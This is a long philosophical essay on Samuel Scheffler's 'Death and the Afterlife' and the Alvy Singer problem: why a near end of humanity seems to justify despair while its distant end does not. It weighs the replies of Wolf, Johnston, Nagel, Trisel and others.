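# Dismay at humanity's near end and calm about its distant end: can both be reasonable?

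## Why the date of humanity's end seems to matter

Most people accept calmly that human beings will not exist for ever, but would expect to be crushed by the news that humanity will die out soon after their own deaths. Whether both attitudes can be reasonable is a fairly new question in the philosophy of value. It comes from two lectures that Samuel Scheffler, a moral and political philosopher at New York University, gave at Berkeley in March 2012. The lectures became the core of his book *Death and the Afterlife*, which also contains replies by the philosophers Susan Wolf, Harry Frankfurt, Seana Shiffrin and Niko Kolodny.

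"The near end" here means the extinction of humanity during or shortly after the lifetimes of people now alive, and "the distant end" means its extinction very far in the future.

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) came to the contrast between dismay at a near end and calm about a distant one through a joke. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* (1977), a mother takes her nine-year-old son, Alvy Singer, to a doctor because he has stopped doing his homework. Alvy has read that the universe is expanding. He explains that the universe is everything, and that "someday it will break apart and that would be the end of everything" (Scrite, *Annie Hall Script*, 2024), so he sees no point in homework. His mother replies that he lives in Brooklyn, which is not expanding. The doctor tells him that none of this will happen for billions of years, and that we have to try to enjoy ourselves in the meantime.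 The philosopher Mark Johnston quotes the doctor's reply in *Death and the Afterlife*, his review of Scheffler's book for Boston Review.

The two adults disagree more than they notice. The mother's answer, that the universe is none of Alvy's business, applies whenever the universe ends. The doctor's comfort depends on the end being billions of years away, and if the long wait is what makes things all right, a short one presumably would not. Scheffler draws out this implication, saying that the boy might have a point if the universe were going to end soon after his own natural life.

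The phrase about his natural life matters because Alvy himself dies young in other versions of the case. Scheffler put the end 10 or 20 years away in NPR's *A Philosopher's 'Afterlife'*, and Johnston first tries six months. But a child with six months to live has reasons to skip his homework that don't depend on what happens to the rest of humanity. Johnston sees this difficulty and turns to a case without it.

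### The asteroid and the empty nurseries

In Scheffler's doomsday scenario, you know that you will live a normal lifespan but that a giant asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after your death. (A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews misstates the interval as thirty years after the life of our generation. That case is much milder, because many of the people you love would by then have had most of their lives.) Scheffler thinks that few of us would be indifferent just because we won't be there to see it. He expects "profound dismay", a phrase he uses only as a placeholder for a range of reactions.

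Part of the dismay is about the people you love. Any of them who outlive you by a month will die suddenly and violently, most of them too early. That would be horrifying even if the asteroid killed only your family and friends. So the doomsday scenario is a poor test of whether the end of humanity as such matters to us.

Scheffler therefore adds the infertility scenario, which he takes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992). No child has been born for more than twenty-five years, and humanity will die out when the people now alive do. They all live out a normal lifespan, so there is no particular person to grieve for in advance.

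In the actual world, too, everyone now alive will die before very long, and governments do not treat this as an emergency. The infertility scenario differs only in that no new people are born. If it strikes us as a catastrophe while ordinary mortality does not, the absence of new people must account for the difference. Scheffler calls the continued life of other people after one's own death "the afterlife", or "the collective afterlife" when he needs to distinguish it from the religious kind. He does not believe in personal survival, and he does not use the term to imply it.

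The infertility scenario is an imperfect control. The last generation would grow old with nobody to nurse them, which is a selfish reason for alarm, but Scheffler replies that the prospect still looks catastrophic even if robots would care for them. The philosopher Travis Timmerman notes in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* that infertility also deprives would-be parents of something that the asteroid does not take from them. He stipulates that in the doomsday scenario society holds together and people go on behaving decently, since it is already obvious why a collapsing economy would be bad for them. Premature deaths can affect reactions to the asteroid, and thwarted parenthood can affect reactions to infertility, so a reaction that occurs in both scenarios is better evidence than a reaction to either alone.

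### The afterlife conjecture

Scheffler assumes that people in the infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, stop seeing reason to engage in them, and become emotionally detached from them. He calls this the afterlife conjecture. The three changes correspond to the three parts of valuing something, on his account: believing that it is valuable, treating facts about it as reasons for action, and being open to feelings about how it fares. So under the conjecture, people would not only be in low spirits but would entirely stop valuing much of what they now value. Some things would keep their value. Relief from severe pain, for instance, would matter as much as ever. How far the loss would spread is disputed.

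Scheffler assumes the conjecture without trying to prove it. He relies on James's novel and the reader's imagination, and he concedes that guesses of this kind are unreliable and impossible to verify. Johnston complains in Boston Review that the reactions Scheffler attributes to "us" are invariably his own, generalized to everyone. Scheffler partly admits this, since he uses "we" to mean himself and whoever turns out to share his attitudes, primarily people who expect no life after death.

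Scheffler's conjecture is a plausible guess, and the fact that many Americans took the prospect of nuclear war lightly around 1960 is only weak evidence against it. Altshuler (2020) describes their mood in *The Significance of Future Generations*. A report for the Eisenhower administration suggested that such a war could give Americans a chance to show heroism, and in 1961 *Life* and *Time* ran stories in which Americans came out of their bunkers after a few days and rebuilt. The people in those stories expected to survive and to have successors, so we can learn little from their cheerfulness about how people would react if they were certain of having none. The political thinker Hans Morgenthau wrote an editorial the same year, "Death in the Nuclear Age", to counter this mood. He argued, half a century before Scheffler, that people give meaning to their lives partly by leaving works to those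 who come after, and that nuclear war would break this continuity.

### Would and should

Even if the guess is right and people would lose heart, they might be wrong to do so. Scheffler distinguishes three dependency theses at this point. The example of an engineer working on ways to make future buildings safer in earthquakes can illustrate all three.

- **Attitudinal:** many things matter to us only while we are confident that others will live on. The engineer hears that there will be no more children, and puts her plans away.
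- **Evaluative:** many things have value only if others will in fact live on, whatever anyone believes. The plans lose most of their worth on the day humanity becomes infertile, before anybody has noticed.
- **Justificatory:** we have good reason to attach importance to many things only if others will in fact live on. A drug gives the engineer a false belief in future generations, and she returns to work eagerly but without good reason.

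If true, the afterlife conjecture directly supports only the attitudinal thesis. It supports the evaluative and justificatory theses more weakly, as a sign that people tacitly accept them. To argue for this, Scheffler imagines an all-powerful being who offers to make our activities matter to us again, either by restoring future generations or by drugging us into believing in them. He thinks we would not regard these offers as equally good, which suggests that we think our activities get their worth from the existence of later people, not from our belief in them.

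But Scheffler acknowledges that people can tacitly accept something false. Perhaps the activities would keep their value, and the people who lost heart in them would be mistaken. He finds this hard to believe of cancer research or earthquake safety, but he is less sure about scholarship. A historian in the infertile world who loses faith in a planned study of Bulgarian military history may be making a mistake, or may have discovered how much the value of such studies always depended on human history continuing.

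Timmerman grants that people might react as Scheffler predicts, but his main question is whether they should, and his answer is "often 'No'". The distinction matters because evidence about how an infertile population reacted, even if someone could collect it, would not settle whether those reactions were reasonable.

### Losing heart and being sad

"Profound dismay" also covers two reactions that need different justifications. Demoralisation is a loss of confidence that one's present activities are worth doing. Sorrow is grief that something valuable will end, and a person can feel it fully while thinking her work as worthwhile as ever. In his lecture, Scheffler describes the grief and distress we would feel at the destruction of the people and things we love, and then asks, as a further question, whether our projects would still seem worth pursuing.

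Timmerman gives an example that separates sorrow from almost every other reaction. We have overwhelming evidence that intelligent beings will emerge on a distant planet in 2030 and thrive there for hundreds of millions of years. In 2030 we learn that a black hole will destroy the planet just before they emerge. Nobody on Earth is worse off, and the beings never exist to suffer a loss. Timmerman argues that some regret is still fitting, because the world will contain much less good than we had reason to expect. But it would be strange to abandon one's own work over it.

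Someone can also find her work pointless without grieving over humanity's end. Scheffler observes that the end of humanity would also be the end of torture, oppression and pain. An engineer might conclude that the end was welcome on balance. She would then feel no grief, but she would still see no point in earthquake-proofing a city that will soon stand empty.

Alvy is demoralised, which is different from being sad, since a boy could weep for the universe and still hand in his homework. Calm about the distant end, in the sense that matters for the puzzle, means only that people still find their activities worth doing. They may also think it a great pity that everything will one day be over.

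### How far off the distant end is

All three dependency theses leave open how long others must live on. Scheffler's impression is that we need humanity to survive for a "healthy and indefinitely long period" after our deaths, but do not insist that it be immortal, which does not seem possible anyway.

Edmonds (2025), in *Thought experiment 13*, reports that scientists calculate the Sun will run out of fuel in a few billion years, ending any life that remains on Earth. He adds that people may have settled elsewhere by then, so humanity could survive the Sun's death. The fate of the universe as a whole is harder to escape. Johnston writes in Boston Review that it will eventually consist of a subatomic soup too thin for anything recognisably human to exist in.

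These summaries of the physics come from a columnist and a philosopher, and a forecast for the whole universe reaches much further ahead than one for a single star and is more open to revision. But the puzzle depends only on humanity ending at some extremely remote date. Anyone who doubts that it will can suppose it and ask whether an end billions of years away, if it were certain, would be a reason to stop doing homework.

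### Three claims that cannot all be true

Inevitability, a simpler explanation than the date, cannot explain why people accept humanity's distant end but not its near one. The last generation in James's novel also believe that nothing can prevent their end, and they despair. Scheffler uses this fact to explain why inevitability cannot account for our acceptance of ordinary death, and the same reasoning applies to humanity's distant end.

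Surprise is a better explanation. The people in the infertility scenario grew up expecting humanity to continue and then learned that it wouldn't, whereas most of us have long had some idea that the world will not last for ever. Scheffler agrees that such a shock would have its own effects, but he doubts that it explains everything. He thinks people who knew from childhood that they were the last generation would lack from the start the confidence that others had lost. Alvy's case gives some support to this doubt, because his reaction is comic even though he has only just found out that the universe is expanding.

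That leaves the date, and with it the puzzle, which consists of three claims:

- **(A)** A near end would give us good reason for demoralisation.
- **(B)** The distant end gives us no good reason for demoralisation.
- **(C)** The date of humanity's end cannot by itself make demoralisation reasonable in one case and unreasonable in the other.

A is the claim that a near end gives good reason for demoralisation, and B is the claim that the distant end does not. C, the parity claim, amounts to saying that either both give good reason for demoralisation or neither does, provided that the two cases differ only in date. A and C together imply that the distant end gives good reason for demoralisation, which contradicts B. Any two of the claims are consistent with each other, so giving up one is enough to remove the contradiction.

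The proviso "by itself" needs some care, because changing the date of humanity's end changes other things too. If the end comes later, more generations live before it, and there is more time to find a cure for cancer and for it to help people. Someone could agree that the date alone makes no difference but insist that these things do. A, B and C therefore clash only if we read "by itself" broadly, so that the parity claim excludes both the date and everything that changes with it as reasons for different attitudes. Much of the dispute over C is about whether any of these can justify dismay at a near end and calm about a distant one.

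The engineer's abandoned plans support A, since it is hard to see whom they would protect. The comedy of the scene supports B. The attraction of C is harder to explain, but it is what makes Alvy's question troubling. Whatever he learns, makes or passes on will one day have vanished without trace, and it is not clear how a longer wait could make a pointless thing worthwhile. Scheffler feels this attraction too. He suggests that the scene is funny partly because of a nagging sense that perhaps the distant end should affect us as the near one would.

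Four answers are open.

- Deny A: a near end would be a shock, but we ought to recover and carry on, which is Wolf's answer as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports it.
- Deny B: Alvy was right, and everyone else's calm is the mistake.
- Deny C: something that comes with a later date does make present activities worth doing, so both attitudes can stand.
- Hold that A and B, as people ordinarily assert them, report feelings and not reasons, a view towards which Scheffler leans when he puts our calm down to our inability to think properly about billions of years.

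If the last answer is right, there need be no conflict to resolve. "We would despair at a near end" and "we do not despair at the distant one" can both be true descriptions of people, and neither contradicts a claim about what is reasonable. This answer also differs in practice from the denial of A. Wolf advises the demoralised to get over it because their activities are still worth doing. Someone who thinks that no reasons support either attitude can predict or hope that the demoralised will recover, but cannot tell them that they have made a mistake.

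## The case for revising our dismay at a near end

Susan Wolf uses Alvy Singer to argue that lasting despair at a near end would be a mistake. In "The Significance of Doomsday", her commentary on Scheffler's lectures, she agrees with him that our confidence in humanity's survival plays an enormous role in how we understand our activities and their value, according to *Comments to Death and the Afterlife* (2014), a set of notes on an anonymous reader's blog. She thinks that even committed hedonists might lose interest in their pleasures if they faced doomsday, though perhaps only because so much of what people value involves other people. But she doubts that anyone would have good reason to stay disheartened.

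### From a distant end to a near one

Scheffler thinks that a near end might vindicate Alvy, and Wolf draws the opposite conclusion. Suppose the end is eighty years away. Alvy still has a whole life in which to use his arithmetic, and the people around him still need things that an educated adult can do for them. He has about as much time and reason to do his homework as any other nine-year-old. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

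1. The end of the universe in billions of years does not make Alvy's homework pointless.
2. If something is worth doing even though humanity will one day end, an earlier date for that end cannot by itself make it pointless.
3. So a near end would not by itself make Alvy's homework pointless, or our own work.
4. People who learned of a near end would feel shaken and disoriented at first, but the news would give them no good reason to stay that way.
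5. So they could in time "snap out of it".

Step 1 is the ordinary view of Alvy. Step 2 is the parity claim, and the argument depends mostly on it. According to *Comments to Death and the Afterlife*, Wolf finds the difference between our reactions to the two ends troubling because she takes human beings to be rational. That is a good reason to ask what justifies the difference, but a weaker reason to conclude that nothing does. It even gives some support to the other side. If people are rational, their dismay at a near end presumably has a reason too, and we should look hard for that reason before telling anyone to stop being dismayed.

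Wolf can answer that shock explains the first reaction without justifying it. Her case then depends on whether the dismay would survive reflection. This may be why she says, according to the same notes, that she cannot fully separate how we should react from how we would. "Snap out of it" is partly advice and partly a prediction, and the prediction needs evidence about how people adapt to bad news.

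The phrase "no good reason" also leaves open how strong Wolf's conclusion is. She may mean only that no one is rationally required to despair, so a woman who never regained confidence in her work would not be making a mistake. To deny that a near end gives good reason for demoralisation, Wolf must also hold that the woman is wrong about her work and that it is as worthwhile as it ever was.

### What a near end would still take away

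Wolf thinks the last generation's lives would be unhappy but meaningful. A nurse in the infertility scenario might cry on the way to work every morning and still be right that her patients need her. Since Wolf already predicts that people would be miserable, her opponents have to show that those people would be right to think their work worthless.

She also grants that some work would lose its purpose. Scheffler thinks a project is vulnerable if its success may lie far in the future, or if its value may come from benefiting large numbers of people over a long period. The search for a cure for cancer has both features. Even the best research done today may be only an early step towards a cure, and a cure discovered next year would help people only for as long as there were people to help. He thinks much scientific and medical research has at least one of these features, as does a good deal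 of political activism, institutional reform, construction and environmental protection. Such work is a large share of what people do for a living, so her concession is a big one.

Wolf treats giving up projects because the end is near as an ordinary change of plans. When the facts that bear on a goal change, people reconsider the goal. A town that planned a new school will drop the plan if all the young families move away, and nobody infers that life has lost its point. Scheffler anticipated this explanation and thinks it misses what is interesting. He is not surprised that people give up goals they know they cannot reach. He finds it more surprising that they so readily work for goals that others will reach only after they are dead. This is a fair defence of his example against the charge of triviality, but it does not undermine Wolf's argument. A researcher who drops her project because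 nobody will live to benefit has lost confidence in one activity, and she may be able to take up another.

However, the concession damages the second step of the argument. Much of the cancer research that is worth doing if humanity has billions of years left would be pointless if humanity had fifty, because an earlier end affects whether a cure arrives and whom it helps. So the parity claim cannot hold for everything people do, at least in its broad form, which excludes whatever changes with the date.

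Wolf could restrict the claim to activities that achieve their full value among people already alive. The claim would then be true of Alvy's homework, but it would also be very close to the conclusion she wants. Anyone who accepts that an activity is of this kind already accepts that a near end would leave it worth doing. Readers who doubt that history or painting is of this kind will not apply the restricted claim to them. The case therefore depends less on Alvy than on showing that enough activities qualify.

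### Beauty, wisdom and help

Wolf says that people facing a near end could still find the time and motivation to "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other". According to *Comments to Death and the Afterlife*, she thinks artists and scholars could stop working but probably wouldn't, because many of them hope only to contribute something small to their own generation. A string quartet rehearsing for a concert on Friday, for example, would still have an audience. She also argues that comforting and caring for others would still be meaningful. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, agrees with her on this and thinks there are further reasons to deny that our lives depend on future generations for their meaning or happiness.

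Harry Frankfurt goes further in his commentary on the lectures, suggesting that even the search for a cure could be worthwhile and enjoyable if no future patient benefited from it. This is harder to accept. A scientist may enjoy the problem as other people enjoy chess, but she would then be doing something different from what she did before, and the people who fund her laboratory might reasonably lose interest.

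Care is Wolf's best example. Relieving a patient's pain does good at once, whether or not anyone will be alive in a hundred years. Scheffler exempts such relief from his conjecture, and he expects friendship to keep considerable importance too. But he notes that friendships ordinarily draw on interests the friends have outside them. If friends lost those interests, they would have less to offer each other. He raises a similar doubt about reading a novel or trying to understand quantum mechanics. We count such activities as parts of a good human life, and when we think of a whole human life, we may assume that it has a place in a chain of generations. If so, these activities might not reward people in the same way once the chain was about to end.

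Although these are only possibilities, as Scheffler acknowledges, they show that the value of helping one another is less secure than it looks. Setting a broken arm is worthwhile on any view, but helping a student finish a thesis is worth roughly what the thesis is worth. If scholarship and art had lost their value, much of the help people now give would lose its value too, leaving mostly nursing and consolation. Wolf must therefore show that pursuing beauty and wisdom would also keep its value, which depends on what each activity requires.

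A different objection to Wolf concerns what connects us to future people. Her examples answer the view that our lives get their meaning from contributing to later generations, since we can contribute to the living instead. But Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, argues that our attachment to humanity matters here, not our contribution to it. Someone can be attached to a thing without being of any use to it, and no amount of good done for her neighbours would then make up for its loss. This is a strong reason for sorrow at a near end, but less clearly a reason for demoralisation. A widower who loved his wife may have no reason to finish the house they were building together, but as much reason as before to go to work.

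### The same premises in reverse

Suppose Wolf is right that the date makes no difference. Someone who feels surer about the near end than about the distant one can then argue as follows:

1. A near end would make much of what we do pointless.
2. If something would be pointless because humanity was about to end, a later date for that end cannot by itself make it worthwhile.
3. So the distant end makes much of what we do pointless already.

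On this argument, Alvy was right, and his mother and the doctor were wrong. The argument is as valid as Wolf's. Each combines the parity claim with a judgement about one end to reject the judgement about the other, so logic alone cannot settle which judgement to keep.

A graduated version of the argument has the same defect. If it is absurd to lose heart over an end billions of years away, it seems absurd at a million years too, and then at a thousand, and perhaps at a hundred. A person who takes these steps one at a time arrives at the doomsday scenario still doing her homework. But she could have started at thirty days after her death, convinced that her work was pointless, and added a year at a time until she despaired over the death of the universe. (The series may show only that there is no sharp boundary between an end that comes too soon and one that is far enough off. People who want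 to keep both attitudes can live with that.)

Johnston, in Boston Review, reaches Alvy's conclusion without using the parity claim. At a dinner party, a mother told him that nobody can flourish without having children who flourish. The last human beings will have no children, so on her view they will not flourish. But then their parents will not have flourished either, nor will anyone in earlier generations. Johnston calls a requirement that can be met only if the line of generations never ends a "Ponzi condition", after the fraud in which each investor's returns come from the next investor's money. He thinks the same problem affects the claim that people can live "value-laden" lives, in Scheffler's phrase, only if humanity's future also contains such lives. Since humanity will end, that claim would imply that nobody has ever lived a value-laden life.

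The regress depends on that exact claim. If our lives needed only that there be people after us, whatever those people's lives were like, then only the last generation would lack what it needed, because every earlier generation has successors. So a person who thinks that a near end would justify despair doesn't have to agree with Alvy.

Johnston doubts that this position is stable. He would find a future in which human beings were docile food for aliens, or did nothing but take part in reality shows, as demoralising as no future at all. In his replies, Scheffler moves somewhat closer to this view, allowing that matters might be different if we expected our successors to be thoroughly depraved. But requiring that successors not be depraved is much weaker than requiring that they live worthwhile lives, and it does not start the regress.

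### Which judgement is firmer?

If both arguments are valid, a reasonable person will keep whichever starting judgement she has better grounds for. Wolf's has the advantage of concerning the world we live in. People who know that humanity will end constantly check the judgement that their work is worthwhile against the work itself. Nobody has checked the judgement about a near end in this way. It rests on imagination and fiction, and Hiller gives reasons to distrust the fiction. In both P. D. James's novel and Alfonso Cuarón's 2006 film version, something besides the lack of successors makes people behave badly. In the novel, part of the social breakdown begins when people hoard goods because no younger generation will look after them in old age. The film ends with the birth of a child, yet the factions go on fighting.

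But a judgement can be firm merely because nobody has examined it. If Scheffler is right that we cannot think properly about billions of years, we may be calm about the distant end only because we haven't thought it through. People can picture an end thirty days after their own death, so it could be reasonable to put more trust in their reaction to that case. Inattention is the likely source of error in our judgement about the distant end, and fright is the likely source in our judgement about the near one.

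More specific judgements hold up better than our dismay or our calm. Alvy's homework still seems worth doing after careful thought about the heat death of the universe, and designing an earthquake-proof city that will stand empty still seems pointless after the fright has worn off. They hold up because we can say what the homework is for and what the city lacks. Someone confident of both judgements has a reason to doubt the parity claim, and no reason yet to revise her view of either end.

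Wolf's conclusion is comforting, but that is not a further reason to accept it. Most readers would like her to be right, because her direction lets people carry on with their work, while the other implies that a depressed nine-year-old is right. Johnston says openly that we should hope the claim behind his regress is false. He also recommends forgetting about humanity's eventual end, because the thought can "uselessly demoralize us". This is sensible advice about what to think about, but it would be just as sensible if the thought gave us excellent grounds for demoralisation. An argument with only comfort to recommend it would be no better than Scheffler's drug, which restores people's confidence by giving them a false belief.

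Rejecting Alvy's conclusion need not be wishful thinking. Suppose a surgeon set a child's broken leg in the year 1400. If the reverse argument implies that she might as well not have bothered, because the Sun will one day burn out, then most people have better grounds for thinking that she did something worthwhile than for believing any general principle about dates. They can reject the implication because it is implausible, not just because it is unwelcome.

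Johnston defends this point in Boston Review. He lists ordinary joys, such as eating, talking, making love, raising children and listening to music, and calls them self-standing because they do not need later events to make them legitimate. He thinks that even in the last days people might be thankful for all the good that human lives had contained, as some people are thankful when they are dying. He says horror would mute this response but would not make it wrong. His examples are strong evidence against the view that everything is pointless unless humanity goes on forever, but weaker evidence against the more modest view that a near end would make many things pointless, since no one disputes that people could still enjoy eating.

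### Religious expectations of the end

People have lived with the thought that the world might end at any time. The reviewer of Scheffler's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points this out and complains that neither Scheffler nor his critics draw on religious thought. In the Psalms, the whole cosmos will "wear out like a garment". Biblical writers often assume that human life may end soon, or that nobody can know when it will end, and they demand compassion and help for people in distress. These demands overlap closely with Wolf's list of what would still be worth doing.

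The precedent is useful because it comes from outside philosophy and fiction. It shows that a long and serious tradition saw no contradiction between expecting the end and living with purpose. It has two weaknesses as support for Wolf. First, people who do not know the date can hope that it is far off, whereas the last generation in the infertility scenario cannot. Second, the Talmud holds that people should keep hoping for mercy even when a sword is at their neck, and Scheffler's scenarios rule that hope out by stipulation.

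The other weakness is that believers had something other than humanity to give their lives purpose. Scheffler says people have valued a personal afterlife partly for the prospect of justice and the assurance that their lives serve some larger purpose. On the last day of the world, a person with that assurance has a reason to be kind that unbelievers lack. The reviewer would object that personal immortality is much less central to religion than philosophers suppose. That may be so, but the purpose still comes from God and does not end when humanity does. The precedent therefore helps Wolf mainly with the duties that unbelievers also recognise, the duties of care that were already her strongest case.

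### Scheffler's reply

In his replies to the commentators, Scheffler writes, "I do not claim to have a solution to the Alvy Singer problem." This does not commit him to Wolf's conclusion, since a person can have good grounds for each of several claims, see that they conflict, and not yet know which is false. But he has no principle that explains why the near end should trouble us when the distant one does not. His case that demoralisation would be reasonable therefore has to rest on particular activities, and he is surer about some than others.

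Scheffler's lecture offers a possible defence against the charge of irrationality, though he developed it for another purpose. Many people take comfort in thinking that friends and family will outlive them. A critic might call this silly, since those people will die soon enough too. This criticism rests on the same point as the parity claim, that a later end is still an end. Scheffler replies that the viewpoint from which the comfort looks irrational has no special authority. If people make no error of reasoning and rely on no false belief, he says, "the basis for criticism is obscure".

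The same could be said for someone who despairs at a near end and is calm about a remote one. But it could also be said for Alvy, who has his physics right and makes no obvious logical error. A defence that covers both of them can show that a reaction is beyond criticism without showing that it is the one we have reason to have.

Wolf and Scheffler also disagree about what the imagined despair would reveal. Scheffler thinks it would show the limits of our egoism, because the nonexistence of strangers would upset us more than our own mortality does. According to Johnston in Boston Review, Wolf and Frankfurt object that people would have a self-regarding reason to fear a near end, because it would wreck their ability to value anything. Scheffler replies that the word "egoism" matters little, and that it would still be remarkable that we are so vulnerable to the fate of people we will never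 meet.

This objection is in tension with Wolf's main argument. The more quickly people could recover from their despair, the less a near end would threaten their own lives, and the weaker their selfish reason for wanting humanity to continue. Any remaining concern would look more like concern for humanity itself. Wolf encourages such concern and, according to *Comments to Death and the Afterlife*, ends her commentary by urging that our belief in a human future should make us care about it with renewed vigour.

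Scheffler does not treat the less comforting way out as unreasonable. He never says that Alvy is right, but he is careful not to explain our calm by claiming that we "cannot be talked into being troubled" by the extremely remote future.

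## The case for being troubled by the distant end too

Nearly a century before the film, Tolstoy asked Alvy's question about everything he did. In his 1882 memoir, *A Confession*, he writes that he was not yet fifty, healthy, famous and happily married, with an estate that was growing without any effort on his part, when he began to ask why he was managing the estate, educating his son and writing books. He found that he could not go on until he knew. In its simplest form, his question was "What will come of what I do today and tomorrow?" He concluded that nothing would, because he would die and people would sooner or later forget what he had done. He saw no reason to do anything, and he came close to suicide.

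Tolstoy is writing here about his own death, but his reasoning extends to humanity's because he considers, and rejects, the things that people usually count on to outlast them. He compares himself to a traveller who clings to a bush inside a well, licking drops of honey from its leaves while a dragon waits below and two mice gnaw through the branch. The honey stood for his love of his family and of writing, which no longer gave him pleasure. His wife and children would die too, so raising children only passed the problem on. His books would also disappear and be forgotten. Children, works and memory are most of what the collective afterlife offers someone who expects no other kind, and Tolstoy thought they delayed the loss without preventing it.

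Other writers apply the thought to humanity directly. Trisel (2004), in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, quotes the Christian philosopher William Lane Craig, who argues that because the human race will die out, the work of scientists, doctors and diplomats makes no difference in the end. The argument has three steps:

1. An activity is worth doing only if something it achieves will last forever.
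2. Nothing that anyone achieves will last forever, because humanity will end and the universe will eventually keep no trace of it.
3. So no activity is worth doing.

Unlike the reversed version of Wolf's argument, this one doesn't depend on the parity claim or on any judgement about a near end. On this argument, the doctor in *Annie Hall* doesn't help Alvy by telling him that the end is billions of years away, because billions of years fall as far short of forever as an afternoon does. The second step is hard to dispute, so anyone who wants to resist the conclusion has to reject the first.

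### A chain of generations

A more modest requirement has the same result as Tolstoy's, which a reader may find too demanding. Suppose our work does not have to last forever and only has to contribute to later lives that are themselves worth living. This sounds reasonable, and it seems close to Scheffler's description of humanity as a "thriving, ongoing enterprise" against which we judge what matters. But it leads to the regress that Johnston describes in Boston Review.

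In its strict form, the premise is that any generation's activities are worthwhile only because the next generation's are. The last generation has no successors, so its activities are not worthwhile. It follows that the previous generation's activities are not worthwhile either, and so on back to ours.

The length of the chain makes no difference. If humanity lasted another billion years, at four generations a century, the argument would take forty million steps to reach us instead of three or four. Every step applies the same general premise, which is either true or false, so the forty-millionth step is as secure as the first. If each step were instead a merely probable inference, doubts would accumulate until the conclusion had very little support.

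Only an endless series of generations would escape this argument, because it would have no last generation for the argument to start from. Even then, the premise would be compatible with every generation's activities being worthwhile or with none of them being so. If each generation gets all its worth from the next, no generation ever produces any, just as a Ponzi scheme with an endless supply of investors would never collapse but would still have no earnings of its own. So immortality for the species would not explain why anything is worth doing, which suggests that the problem is the premise and not our mortality.

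The argument depends on the words "only because". If pupils at a school learn arithmetic only to teach it to the next class, and the school closes, then the last class has learned it for nothing, and so has every class before it. But if the pupils also use arithmetic to check their change and work out how much wood a shelf needs, each class benefits from the lessons whatever happens to the next one. The last class still misses the benefit of teaching others, and some of that loss may pass back to earlier classes in ever smaller amounts, but it no longer makes everyone's education worthless.

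In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the philosopher John Danaher identifies the disputed premise, which he calls the transference principle: if one generation's lives lack value and meaning, so do the lives of every generation before it. Danaher doubts the principle, following an argument in Kauppinen's *Flourishing and Finitude* (2014). Kauppinen thinks that our actions need a realistic chance of making a difference to later people, but that those people need not flourish themselves. Under this weaker requirement, a generation's lives can gain some value or meaning from successors who are worse off, so the lives of every earlier generation don't lack value and meaning just because one later generation's do.

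Scheffler probably never held the premise, and Johnston says he is unsure whether Scheffler would accept it. Scheffler does write that, if humanity had no future, "the very idea that things matter" would no longer be secure in our thinking. Taken alone, that sounds like a claim about everything. But he allows exceptions for pain relief, friendship and, more awkwardly for the regress, the survival of humanity. Humanity's survival would matter greatly to people in the infertile world, although they know it will not happen. Its importance to them cannot come from successors, since they have none. If one thing can matter without support from the future, "only because" is too strong as a general rule, and it is an open question how many other things can matter in the same way.

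### Is there anything left except honey?

Johnston blocks the regress by appealing to self-standing joys, which need nothing from later generations. Kauppinen thinks parts of this answer sound like Tolstoy's traveller licking honey off the leaves. He grants that there is a lot to be said for living in the present, but finds it shallow and even desperate to give up the ordinary kinds of significance that depend on a continuing human history. The objection is serious because, if we can avoid Alvy's conclusion only by settling for food, conversation and sunsets, we have conceded most of his argument.

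However, Johnston's list contains more than pleasures. It also includes using one's intellect, raising children, finding a reasonable way to live together, and helping people in distress. The honey in Tolstoy's fable stood for his family and *War and Peace*. Tolstoy describes a man who can no longer enjoy what most people would count as the best things in life. That he stopped enjoying them shows how powerful the thought of death was for him, but not that he had been wrong to enjoy them before.

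Johnston similarly says that Alvy's real problem is that he is "neurotically joyless". This may well be true, but a joyless boy can still be right about the universe. To show that Alvy is wrong, we need a reason to reject the demand that things last.

### What will matter in a million years

Thomas Nagel gives the shortest reply in *The Absurd* (2013), first published in 1971. He argues that if nothing we do now will matter in a million years, as people often remark, then "by the same token" the state of things in a million years does not matter now. That includes the fact that our present activities will no longer matter then, so this fact gives us no reason to stop what we are doing.

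Alvy's mother asked what the universe had to do with him, and Nagel gives a reason why the answer might be "nothing". If a million years is long enough that what we do now won't matter then, it should also be long enough that what happens then doesn't matter now.

But "by the same token" depends on the relation between the present and the future being symmetrical, which it is not always. Suppose a town is planning a sea wall, and an engineer discovers that a storm will wash it away without trace in ten years. Nothing about building the wall will matter in fifty years, but the state of the coast in fifty years can still matter today. If the town wanted the wall to protect its residents' grandchildren, the fact that it will be gone by then is an excellent reason not to build it. A defender of Alvy can say that all human activity is like the sea wall.

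So Nagel's remark does not by itself refute Alvy, but Alvy's defenders must explain how a fact about the remote future bears on what we do today. This is easy for the wall, which the town is building for people who will live there in fifty years. A late failure counts against an activity when the activity is meant to achieve something that far ahead. Alvy's arithmetic isn't meant to achieve anything a million years from now, and neither is a hip operation or a village fête. Trisel notes that Nagel also denies that an activity needs another after it to be justified. A hip operation succeeds if the patient can walk, whatever she then does with her time.

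Nagel does not dismiss the feeling behind Alvy's question. According to Trisel, he thinks the standard arguments for absurdity fail, yet are attempts to express something hard to state but "fundamentally correct". So his reply rejects a bad argument from remote time but leaves room for other reasons to find life absurd.

### How the standard rises

Trisel attacks the demand for permanence itself and uses Tolstoy to explain where it comes from. Tolstoy had earlier judged himself by whether he was making progress, and by that standard his novels were still successes when he began to despair. Trisel thinks Tolstoy had by then added, without noticing, the condition that people never forget his work. When his work failed to meet this condition, he thought he had discovered a flaw in the work, although only his standard had changed.

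Tolstoy describes the same change differently, saying that life had intoxicated him and that he was now sober. This is a real disagreement, since people sometimes raise their standards because they have learned something. A student who once thought her essays brilliant may be right to think less of them later. To decide whether Tolstoy had learned something or had only raised his standard, we have to ask whether the new standard gives sensible answers.

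Trisel describes a case in which helping someone is worthwhile even though humanity is about to end. A young girl has fallen down a well and is screaming in pain. Her father learns that humanity will die out in two weeks, and tells the people around him that there is no point in helping her. They look at him with disgust and pull her out. They think that helping is worthwhile if it relieves her suffering, and they are right. If help is worth giving with two weeks left, it is certainly worth giving with billions of years left. So an activity can be worth doing without achieving anything everlasting, which answers Tolstoy's question "Why, then, do anything?"

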